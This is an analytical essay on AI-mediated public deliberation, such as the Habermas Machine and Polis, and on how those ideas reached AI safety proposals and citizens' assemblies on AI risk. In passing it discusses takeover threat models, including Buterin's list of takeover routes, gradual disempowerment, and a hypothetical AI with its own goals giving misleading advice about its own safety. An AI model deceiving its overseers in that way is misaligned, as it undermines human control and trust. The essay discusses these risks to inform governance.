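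### What the Habermas Machine achieved

The study involved 5,734 people in Britain, but only 439 of them took part in the comparison with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator and received written instructions and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the AI's. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

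The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the system would beat a professional. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The criticism round helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might favour a revision because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the new statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. Members ranked these lower than the statements that used the criticisms.

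Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

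Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect, since division did not change in 75 groups whose members rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Human mediators also seem to have brought people together in the rounds where their statements won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. AI's practical advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and could serve any number of groups.

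Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the system gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in its original statements and 0.36 in its revised ones, so it did not simply side with the majority. Even so, when a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than the minority did (in 20% to 26%).

As in the jury theorem, that helps only if most members start out right. The experiment cannot show how often they do, because Tessler and colleagues asked about public policy and did not score the answers for accuracy. The system doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They also measured people's views only immediately before and after the discussions, and the decisions had no consequences for the participants.

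*Computation and Deliberation*, a reply in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation leaves little chance to build such relationships. That may not matter much for a single statement, but it matters more if the group has to keep working together.

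### One mediator for everyone

A mediator used by millions of people might make their opinions more alike. Tessler and colleagues provide some evidence on this from an online assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation recruited to match the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions.

Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

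Habermas would expect separate groups to reach similar conclusions if they were responding to the same good arguments. But they would also do so if one AI system had nudged every group the same way. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They found no significant link between the direction the AI's statements leaned and the direction people's opinions moved.

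This is reassuring, but the test is fairly weak. The software's placements accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. Because the test compares statements that leaned more with statements that leaned less, it could miss a bias that affected every group equally, such as always wording one side's argument more attractively. A better test would give the same questions to groups using different AI systems and to groups with human mediators.

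A shared influence would also limit how much anyone could learn by adding more groups. If the errors of n groups correlate with one another at ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent groups. With a correlation of 0.1, the assembly's 40 or so groups would be worth about 8 independent ones, and 1,000 groups would be worth about 10. At that level of correlation, no number of groups could be worth more than 10. Supporters of AI mediation stress that it can reach huge numbers of people. This makes participation wider, but it may add very little accuracy if everyone uses the same model.

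A dishonest operator could also use a mediator to persuade. In the experiment, 96% of the statements fell between the most opposed opinions in the group, a range that leaves plenty of room to favour one side. An operator could consistently choose the candidate statements closest to their preferred position, and members might still find the result acceptable. Tessler and colleagues have published their training data, so outsiders can look for this kind of bias in their system, but a company or government running its own mediator might not publish its data.

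### People with AI advisers

Supporters of AI for epistemics usually imagine an AI system that advises people, who then decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people working alone. But people and AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

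The result depended on which was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments with the same design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Designers often show people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence to help them judge its advice, but doing so made no significant difference on average.

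The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is uncertain because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In AI governance, deciding whether to release a model is closer to the first kind of task, and drafting a safety standard is closer to the second.

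AI systems have improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews, where human involvement lowers accuracy. A safety strategist still has a reason to keep people in charge, because these averages come from systems that were, in effect, trying to give the right answer. A system with its own goals might give excellent advice on everything except its own safety. Vaccaro and colleagues make the related point that helping people do better with AI than they would alone is a useful goal where AI does not share human values.

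### The Waves trial in Camden

Waves, a €1 million project led by the British think tank Demos, is testing whether residents will turn up to discuss a local service, which laboratory experiments can't show. Its first trial, in the London borough of Camden, concerns adult social care. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an interim account from January 2026, describes the first two of the trial's four phases.

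More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Demos then randomly selected 41 of them for three online sessions, choosing a group that reflected Camden's population. The wider public was due to comment on the group's ideas before the group reached its final conclusions.

Demos compared discussions led by a trained facilitator with discussions that participants largely ran themselves, with software nudging anyone who had not spoken. Some of the self-run groups sat in silence at first, then improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in these discussions. But one participant reported that two people in their group "hardly said a word", and several found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. An opportunity to speak is a weaker standard than the equal turn-taking that Woolley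 and colleagues measured.

Some of the conversation was audio only, and several participants said they would have preferred to see one another. Demos, which runs the project, concluded that video matters for building relationships and that it is still unclear whether the discussions can work without human facilitators. The account does not say whether the residents' ideas changed Camden's care services. The 41 people had already chosen to answer a question about care, so they are probably more interested in it than their neighbours.

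### What carries over to decisions about AI risk

The strongest argument for using these tools on AI risk is that they could help draft agreements. If several AI companies accepted the same facts about a danger and wanted a common safety standard, a mediator that quickly produced wording they could all accept would be useful. The experiments suggest that AI can do this at least as well as an amateur mediator.

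However, the participants in those experiments had little to gain from lying. Tessler and colleagues say that people must be prepared to contribute in good faith, and a company negotiating limits on its own products might not be. Since criticism from the minority gave its views more weight in the final text, a company could exaggerate its objections to win a weaker standard. Researchers could test this by paying some participants according to how far they pull the statement towards an assigned position.

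The evidence is harder to apply to judgements of how dangerous AI is, because nobody has a record of estimating extinction risk that researchers could score, as they can with checkers or images of birds. Without such a record, researchers cannot know whether people or AI systems are better at the task, which determined whether combining them helped in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

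Researchers could better test whether AI mediation makes groups more accurate by asking questions whose answers arrive later. For example, before a laboratory publishes the results of a safety test, groups could predict them, discuss their predictions through an AI mediator and predict again. If mediation increased agreement but not accuracy, that would be a serious warning against relying on it for questions about risk. Even a good result might not carry over to a decision to release a dangerous system, because the test would use problems that recur often enough to check, and such a decision might have no close precedent.

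Paid volunteers who agree with a statement after 15 minutes have not shown that they would accept a lasting and costly limit on AI. The British assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and people would need that testimony far more on AI risk than on the minimum wage. A trial with expert testimony, several weekends of discussion and a follow-up survey a year later would be slower and more expensive, but it would be much closer to the decisions that safety strategists care about.

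## How the ideas and people reached AI safety proposals

Polis, Community Notes and Taiwan now appear in several plans for dealing with advanced AI, but the links between the two fields are easy to overstate. Some writers cite ideas from the other field, some people work in both, and some organisations share a funder or attend the same meeting. Two groups can also reach the same idea independently. Citations are the best evidence of borrowing, although a familiar name in a list may not have influenced the proposal.

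### An idea from AI safety in Taiwan

One of the earliest links runs from AI safety to Taiwan. In comments on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, Tang writes that vTaiwan followed the model of "CBV" (coherent blended volition) in 2015. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed CBV in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, who had proposed that a superintelligent system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The system would have to work out what that was, since nobody can ask people what they would want under those conditions. Goertzel preferred to blend the views people actually hold into something they could all recognise as partly their own.

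Polis does something similar when it looks for statements that opposing groups both support. However, Tang made the remark years later, to readers who already knew the debate. The insiders' study also describes vTaiwan's aim as "rough consensus", a phrase from internet engineering. The remark is fairly good evidence that Tang knew about AI safety ideas by 2015, but weak evidence that those ideas shaped vTaiwan.

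In May 2023, as Taiwan's digital minister, Tang signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On LessWrong, Tang says that AI better than the best human scientists could disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, but expects that it won't, because researchers will find good enough ways to keep correcting such systems and progress is slow enough to give them time. In April 2025 Tang summarised "AI 2027" for a Taiwanese business magazine, took its warning seriously and argued for sustained spending on safety research. Tang did not address Landemore's earlier objection that the scenario treats the public as people for elites to protect.

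### The Deliberative Alignment Forum

People from the two fields met more regularly in the Deliberative Alignment Forum, a series of discussions that began in March 2023 and ran for seven months. Its members included Polis co-founder Colin Megill, Saffron Huang of CIP, and Alice Siu of the Stanford lab that later helped run Taiwan's online assembly. It also included Michiel Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine, Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute, and Teddy Lee and Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI.

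The forum's main product was a paper by Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. Its writers came from organisations including CIP, Remesh (a company that makes software for large group discussions) and the AI Objectives Institute (a nonprofit interested in both AI risk and public deliberation). The paper starts from the belief that humanity should choose its own future. It argues that whoever sets the goals of the most powerful systems in effect chooses that future, so humanity has to set them, because goals set any other way might stop people from pursuing the future they want.

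Konya and colleagues therefore try to specify the "will of humanity" precisely enough for a computer to use. They define it as every person's considered judgements about all possible futures, and represent it as a matrix with a row for each person, much like the table of votes in Polis. They do not say how to combine the rows into a decision, which is a large omission because Polis and a majority vote can pick different winners from the same votes. They admit that some readers may find this unsatisfactory, but hope that stating the problem precisely will help others solve it.

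The paper draws its urgency from AI safety, warning that a race to superhuman AI is under way and that failing to align such systems could be catastrophic. It adds the hope that better AI would improve public deliberation, which would then guide AI better. By then, supporters of digital democracy were writing about the same danger as safety researchers, but gave a different answer to whose wishes an AI system should follow.

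These contacts led mainly to AI companies. OpenAI ran its grant programme and later worked on the Model Spec, and Huang left CIP for Anthropic. Anthropic still wrote its 2026 constitution without a public process, so these personal links don't guarantee that a company will use the method. The forum seems to have had less contact with longtermist strategists. No one from Forethought is among its named participants, although some members chose to remain anonymous.

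### Buterin and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin makes the clearest citations. He published his essay on Community Notes while visiting Taiwan in August 2023, and held a public conversation with Tang in Chinese on the same trip, according to BlockTempo, a Taiwanese cryptocurrency site. The timing suggests that Tang influenced the essay, but Buterin said he admired Community Notes because it came close to cryptocurrency values, such as open code and no central judge. Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes* reports that X's head of product and its owner, Elon Musk, both shared that part of the essay.

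Later that year Buterin set out d/acc, his programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He argues that open societies do well when defence is easy, because people don't need to submit to a strong protector. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), lists ways an AI system might take over the world and matches a defence to each. People would need better cybersecurity if it hacked computers, and vaccines, air filters and early detection if it released a plague. If it persuaded people to trust it, or to distrust one another, they would need "info-defense".

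Digital democracy falls under this last heading. According to Unchained, another cryptocurrency publication, the 2023 essay praised Community Notes and prediction markets and mentioned Polis as a tool that helps communities make better judgements. By 2025 Buterin thought he had treated Polis as an afterthought, so he tried to connect it to the rest of the programme. He now argues that similar ideas motivate Polis and Community Notes. Community Notes has to work among people who may be trying to cheat, while Polis suits people who are reasonably willing to cooperate, but progress on one should help with the other.

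If powerful AI is only a few years away, Buterin recommends making companies and users legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could need three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one without military ties, to keep running. This would spread power among institutions, but Buterin does not propose that the public decide when to withhold a signature.

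Buterin does mention Taiwan in this part of the essay, as an example of a country experimenting with liability for false advertising. He refers to the law that followed the 2024 citizens' assembly but not to the assembly itself. The example would work just as well if officials had written the law without an assembly.

The programme draws more on plurality in its ideas about funding. Many defensive technologies benefit everyone but earn little, so they need something like quadratic funding. Buterin accepts the criticism that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, in which visible apps attract donations and the software they depend on gets nothing. In his newer proposal, "deep funding", jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Each juror answers only a few, and anyone can submit an AI model that answers the rest. The mixture of models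 that best matches the jurors' answers then determines the payments. A funder could use this to support open-source vaccines or security software without asking the public to settle any question about AI risk.

D/acc also brought these ideas to new audiences. In 2024 Buterin discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with longtermist roots, where the host praised his thinking about "collective deliberation". That November, a conference for Ethereum developers included a day on d/acc, with "public epistemics" among its themes. The day ended with the *d/acc closing panel* (2024), in which Buterin appeared with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Hanson is an early advocate of prediction markets, one of several sources of d/acc's interest in collective judgement.

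### What the longtermist texts cite

Forethought's main argument about AI for epistemics developed with little help from digital democrats. Lukas Finnveden wrote the two founding essays in 2024, after the forum had met and Buterin had published his first d/acc essay. Neither argument draws on Polis, Community Notes, Taiwan or CIP. In the January essay, Finnveden credits many of the ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. Finnveden's models for trustworthy institutions are both expert bodies: GiveWell, which evaluates charities and publishes its reasoning, and the Congressional Budget Office, which provides non-partisan analysis to the US Congress. The previous work listed in the August essay, written for Forethought, is about forecasting and persuasion.

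Finnveden nonetheless reached some conclusions similar to those of digital democrats. He wants institutions with different political affiliations to check whether an AI system is trustworthy, or to train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the systems converge. Like Community Notes, his proposal treats agreement between opponents as a reason for trust. But his institutions would need the technical skill to test an AI system, while anyone with an account in good standing can rate a note.

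In his January essay for Forethought, Finnveden also points out that people can agree on a method more easily before anyone knows which side it will favour. If an AI system had already contradicted one party on a controversial question, that party would have a motive to call it unreliable. Ovadya and colleagues similarly say that a company seeking public input should fix its criteria for accepting the results beforehand. Finnveden and the digital democrats probably faced the same problem rather than one copying the other, since people have long tried to settle the rules of a contest before it starts.

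In Finnveden's essays, the people who most need good advice are in AI companies and governments. But he also wants opposition parties to get powerful AI tools at about the same time as governments, so that each can check the other. He proposes this democratic safeguard because he worries about concentrated power. He discusses the public mainly when proposing to survey different groups about what would make them trust an AI system. OpenAI and CIP, by contrast, had already asked the public which risks and rules mattered most.

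The borrowing became explicit in 2025, when Forethought named one of its design sketches "community notes for everything". People at the Future of Life Foundation, which had begun to focus on AI for human reasoning, borrowed more widely in proposing a "full epistemic stack". This set of shared tools would let people trace a claim in a news article back through its citations to the original data and see the best arguments against it, with AI systems doing most of the clerical work. The proposal describes Community Notes as an early success that these tools could support, and borrows Tang's phrase that machines should be "in the human loop".

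The stack handles trust differently from Community Notes. X applies one rule to everyone and requires approval from opposing camps for each note. The foundation's proposal would put as little judgement as possible in the shared records, so that each application and each reader can decide which sources to trust. This is closer to the Taiwanese app Message Checker, whose users choose their own filters. The foundation's approach would stop one camp from vetoing a correction, but people who distrust every good source could keep doing so.

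Some of the people had also begun to meet by 2025, when Finnveden attended a hackathon on AI for epistemics with about 40 participants. Deger Turan, who had worked on the Deliberative Alignment Forum's paper, either took part or observed. One team tried to combine Polis and Community Notes in a tool where language models simulated extra participants, suggesting statements and voting on them. The team had no working demonstration on the day. Even a finished version would show only the models' guesses about what people believed, so it would be useful for testing a set of questions but a poor substitute for asking the public.

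### How strong the influence was

If digital democracy had never existed, Finnveden's argument would probably look the same. D/acc would lose some good examples and some of its ideas about funding, but it would keep its defences against hacking and disease and its proposals for liability and a hardware pause. Forethought's browser tool would be the hardest to imagine without digital democracy, because it takes its name and its test of broad approval from Community Notes.

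Community Notes came from Twitter, so citing it is not the same as borrowing from digital democrats. Tang claims that Taiwan's use of Polis "informs" the notes on X, YouTube and Facebook. Polis and Community Notes both look for agreement between people who usually disagree. But even though Twitter's first version appeared more than five years after Taiwan's Uber consultation, it ignored raters' viewpoints, and the model that replaced it measures agreement differently from Polis. Twitter's engineers may have taken inspiration from Taiwan, but they did not copy its method.

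AI safety's influence on digital democracy is easier to see than the reverse. CIP named its assemblies after AI alignment, OpenAI paid for ten experiments in democratic input, and Konya and colleagues recast public deliberation as a response to superhuman AI. Digital democrats gained money, a subject for their work and access to AI companies. Longtermists gained a well-known example and some allies, but their own proposals still left most decisions to experts, companies and governments. The contact may still prove important if it leads longtermists to test their tools on the public, as digital democrats do.

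### The Seoul workshop

The closest contact so far between the two fields was a workshop in Seoul on 5 July 2026, alongside ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which supports research on cooperation involving AI, held it with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes technology for a good long-term future. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the workshop. Buterin's very large gift of cryptocurrency to that institute in 2021 also links the two fields financially, but it doesn't show that he had any part in the workshop.

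CAIF's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes roughly fifty participants. They included people who built tools for deliberation, people who worked to protect democratic institutions, researchers from leading AI companies, and people who study how AI might concentrate power.

One example was Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded in 2025. A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks further questions and drafts a policy proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. If enough other people support the idea, it becomes an official proposal that the party's legislators may submit to parliament. The party won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote.

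CAIF overstates Team Mirai's influence when it describes the process as turning conversations into law, because the party has so few seats. Many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men. On divisive questions, the party takes no position of its own. It holds a direct vote and acts only if there is a consensus. Still, the people who run the process also sit in the legislature, which vTaiwan never achieved.

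Habermolt, a debate system that Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built in Singapore, gives AI a larger role by creating an agent that learns a user's views and argues for them in online deliberations. Users can read what their agent said and correct it. Tang became one of the most active users, and the petition site Change.org has since hired the team.

Habermolt's design would let people take part in many more discussions than they have time for, but it may also remove much of the reason for deliberating. Participants at the workshop heard that citizens' assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds, and many thought AI should strengthen those habits before it is used to include more people. An agent can pass on a good counterargument, but the user has to read it and think about it. If users seldom do, Habermolt will mostly record their existing opinions.

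A third project kept the human assembly. Euiyoung Kim, a professor at Seoul National University who sits on South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, convened fifty randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district to discuss climate policy. Other citizens could send in opinions online. AI helped them express themselves clearly, sorted the submissions to show which views were widely shared, and summarised the comments for the assembly members.

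Participants were wary of giving AI too much control over what the public appears to say. They discussed a project, apparently Anthropic's, in which an AI moderator had interviewed 81,000 people and could follow up on whatever they raised. Some pointed out that the moderator chooses what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers. Team Mirai's confirmation step addresses how answers are reported in individual submissions. It would not reveal a pattern across submissions, such as a moderator asking about costs more often than benefits.

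Participants also noticed that discussion usually centers on Polis, Community Notes and a few grand schemes for global democracy, while smaller projects get little attention. The longtermist texts fit this description, since the examples they cite are nearly always the famous ones. A strategist who knew only those examples would miss Kim's assembly, which is probably more relevant to AI governance than a system for correcting social media posts.

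The day included a conversation with David Duvenaud, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper about how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover. As AI gets better at running companies and governments, those that keep people involved may fall behind those that don't. Someone from CAIF asked why this prediction should be more reliable than Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow the food supply, which failed because of new fertilisers. Duvenaud did not rule out an escape, but put the chance that things go well at about one in five. If he is right, better tools for public discussion would help only while governments still had reasons to listen to the public.

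Near the end, the group used Polis on itself, and 57 people cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements, or about 20 per person. They disagreed most with the statement that by 2036 humans would be better off handing decisions to AI agents, because people don't know what they want. They may have been rejecting either the prediction or the reason given for it. vTaiwan had instructed participants in its Uber consultation to make each statement about a single feeling, which avoids this problem.

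The voters agreed most widely with the statement that political incentives will cause most of today's AI tools for cooperation to fail. The voters were a small group who chose to attend, and the statement doesn't define failure. The result still deserves some weight because many of them build or study such tools, although a developer can expect most tools to fail and their own to succeed. Team Mirai has already faced these incentives, and has coped partly by avoiding divisive questions unless a consensus appears. That approach would be hard to apply to proposals to limit AI development, because the companies building the most powerful systems have a great deal to lose.

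## How citizens weigh catastrophic AI risk against present harms

Longtermists who support public deliberation are taking a risk, because the public may care more about scams and lost jobs than about extinction. Polls and citizens' forums offer conflicting evidence on whether it does.

### Polls and prepared opinions

Rose reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think the government urgently needs to regulate AI, though they disagree about who should be in charge. In one survey he cites, people trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, says demand for regulation has surged in recent months but that polls show only broadly which rules people would accept. For example, someone who wants age limits for chatbots and someone who wants a ban on superintelligence can both call regulation urgent.

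Most people have not thought about how AI might escape human control, so their answers to a poll probably depend heavily on the wording of the question and on what they last read. Members of a mini-public learn about the issue before giving their views, but whoever supplies the information can influence the result.

The Swiss technical university EPFL surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and then held a four-day assembly with 40 of them in November 2025, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Just over half of the respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, but 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. More respondents (81%) worried about malicious uses such as hacking, and slightly fewer (59%) worried about job losses.

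Respondents could say they were "very concerned" about every risk, but they could choose at most two priorities for Swiss policy. Protecting personal data came first, chosen by 68% of respondents and accounting for 36.4% of all choices. If the same ratio holds for the other options, about 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI (21.3% of choices) and about 17% chose preventing unemployment (9.1%). Similar numbers of people were worried about uncontrolled AI and job losses, but more than twice as many made uncontrolled AI a priority.

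The assembly had different priorities. One of its five themes was the world of work, with proposals to tax companies whose AI destroys jobs and to pay for retraining. None of its 20 proposals was specifically about AI that people cannot control, but in their preamble the members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

Discussion may have changed the members' minds, or the 40 volunteers may have differed from the other respondents from the start. The task may also have mattered, because members had to write proposals for Swiss society and politicians. Proposing a retraining fund is much easier than proposing a rule for systems that American and Chinese companies build. Members also had to reduce eight groups of issues to five. The project can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the members to rank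 the survey's priorities again at the end.

### The 2023 assembly with OpenAI

The most detailed ranking comes from an alignment assembly that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran with OpenAI in June 2023 to learn which harms from language models the public would like researchers to measure. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, voted online over two weeks. Participants saw two possible endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public" and chose the more important one. They could also add their own endings.

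The software scored each statement by how often it won. A score of 67 means, roughly, that it won two out of every three comparisons. After moderation there were 136 statements, of which CIP had written 92 and participants 44. These were the top five and the bottom three, in paraphrase:

| Rank | Statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand what AI systems are and do not rely on them too much | 67 |
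| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| 4 | AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
| 134 | AI models are dangerous and need the same regulation as nuclear weapons | 35 |
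| 135 | AI models can speak as freely as people | 33 |
| 136 | Regulations and disclaimers disappear and AI runs wild | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, which would have about a 0.3% chance of happening if authorship made no difference. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Citizens Foundation, which provides the voting platform, concludes that the public "expanded" the experts' agenda. The form of the statements may explain part of the result. CIP wrote its own to match tests that researchers could run, such as whether a model pretends to be human. Several of the top five combine two or three concerns, and hardly anyone would oppose a goal such as AI that helps people.

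CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories and concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. Oversight, public understanding and governance came first, and fear of excessive regulation came last by a wide margin. The opening words of the sentence probably influenced this ranking, since someone who has just read "making AI safe" is likely to think of oversight.

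Catastrophic risk ranked higher than the bottom of the table suggests. CIP's "Advanced AI" category, which covers systems that take over or develop a survival instinct, came sixth of 15. Among the 11 categories that described risks rather than ways to deal with them, it came third, behind misuse (which included biological weapons) and inaccurate answers, and ahead of economic disruption, discrimination and privacy. The statement about nuclear weapons came third from last, but it combined a claim about danger with an extreme remedy, and voters may have rejected only the remedy.

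CIP made six recommendations to AI companies, including monitoring the effects of models after release, testing for overreliance, and publishing data on how people use them. None dealt directly with an AI takeover, although an appendix suggested testing models for power-seeking. Because CIP had removed the statement opposing AI altogether, the process could not record how many people wanted companies to stop.

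OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended a discussion with six participants. Its written response agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and cited its existing work on AI literacy, its grants for democratic input and its network of outside testers. OpenAI promised to support research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but set no deadline and did not commit to any specific model changes.

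Despite its name, the assembly was closer to a poll than to a citizens' assembly, because its 1,000 voters heard no experts and did not talk to one another. CIP chose the six participants who met OpenAI from the first people to volunteer. One of the six, who had joined a discussion about chatbots, feared that AI would eventually make every decision better than people do, that governments would come to rely on it, and that this would "make us lose control over our life". This is close to what AI safety researchers call gradual disempowerment.

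### Who sets the agenda

Forums that gave people more time and information also had more influence over what they heard. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit that concentrated on frontier AI. The AI Fringe (2023), a separate series of events, set out to broaden the discussion and include groups that such debates usually leave out. A small People's Panel on AI, made up of members of the public, learned about the subject mainly from the Fringe's sessions. Organisers from Connected by Data, a British campaign for public involvement in decisions about data, ran the panel. Tennison and Davies justify this involvement in *Let's give people power over AI* by arguing that decisions about AI in workplaces and communities must include everyone, "not just the privileged few". The Fringe's choice of subject was reasonable because the summit already gave governments and AI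 companies a place to discuss catastrophe, but it meant that the public panel heard mostly about other things.

Belgium's government gave participants more freedom to choose their topics. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) describes, in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, a panel of 60 people, chosen by lot from 1,170 volunteers, who met over three weekends. To avoid framing the debate, the organisers did not start with a presentation on the main issues. Participants saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defence and recruitment, and then chose their own themes. Guest speakers responded to the points participants raised.

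The panel's nine key messages covered work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human involvement in decisions. None was about losing control of AI. The panel did compare AI with nuclear weapons and landmines when it called for international agreements. It wanted these to cover ethics, including the use of AI in war, as well as climate impact and social justice.

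The organisers had deliberately left out any explanation of how AI works, because they considered the participants' expertise "social and human, not technological". That makes sense for a discussion of deepfakes or teachers' workloads, but it is a serious omission for loss of control. An AI takeover sounds like science fiction to people who have not been told how developers train these systems and why a system might learn a goal they did not intend, and the argument depends on both.

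| Forum | Who chose the topics | Who informed participants | Place of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP and OpenAI, 2023 | CIP, with additions from participants | Nobody, except at the discussion for six | Sixth of 15 categories |
| People's Panel, 2023 | Largely the AI Fringe's programme | Speakers at the Fringe | The Fringe aimed to look beyond it |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Participants | Speakers invited by the organisers | Not among the nine key messages |
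| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Participants | Mainly staff of the host university and other invited speakers | Preamble only |

Company forums usually start from a narrower question. Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on public forums, and Rose, who used to work at Meta, says these have grown into an industry-wide effort to ask people how companies should design AI. Such a forum could produce good advice on chatbots, but people who think a company should not build a particular system at all would have no obvious place to say so. CIP could use any round of its Global Dialogues to ask whether a company should build a particular system.

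An assembly can omit catastrophic risk without its organizers being hostile to the topic. In a late 2023 conversation, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs as *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, Tang said that officials there openly discussed the probability of doom, extinction and limits on AI chips. Yet the assembly that the ministry held a few months later was about false information. Tang also said that a risk that looks minor to a government may be a matter of life and death for a particular group, so the group itself has to report it. No group has experienced extinction, so none could report it in this way.

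In Belgium and Switzerland, participants ended up more favourable to AI. The Belgian panel's average agreement with "the development of artificial intelligence worries me" fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, and trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Participants had seen useful applications but had not studied the case for catastrophic risk, so the figures don't show how studying it would have affected their views. There was also no comparison group. The scores are a crude guide even to the Belgian panel's views. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, yet the panel's first key message warned of unemployment, lost pay and less money for social security.

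Organisers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, how the choice of speakers affects an assembly's recommendations. They could recruit two assemblies in the same way and give both the same briefing on present harms, but add a session on catastrophic risk, with a supporter and a sceptic, to only one. If the recommendations differed widely, the choice of speakers would matter more than the participants' values.

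A forum can also start from risk itself. In October 2025 Project Save the World, a group concerned with global threats, began a five-week "AI Risk Inquiry". Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, although its members signed up themselves instead of being chosen by lot. The group met to discuss AI risk, but it also gave considerable attention to present harms. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* include labels showing where online content came from, and an informed citizens' assembly on unemployment, the environment and deception. Some members also thought it would be safer for companies to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because control would be less concentrated. Many safety strategists fear this because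 nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics of AI safety argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a cause of immediate problems such as bias, or as a source of benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, people worried much more about the immediate harms.

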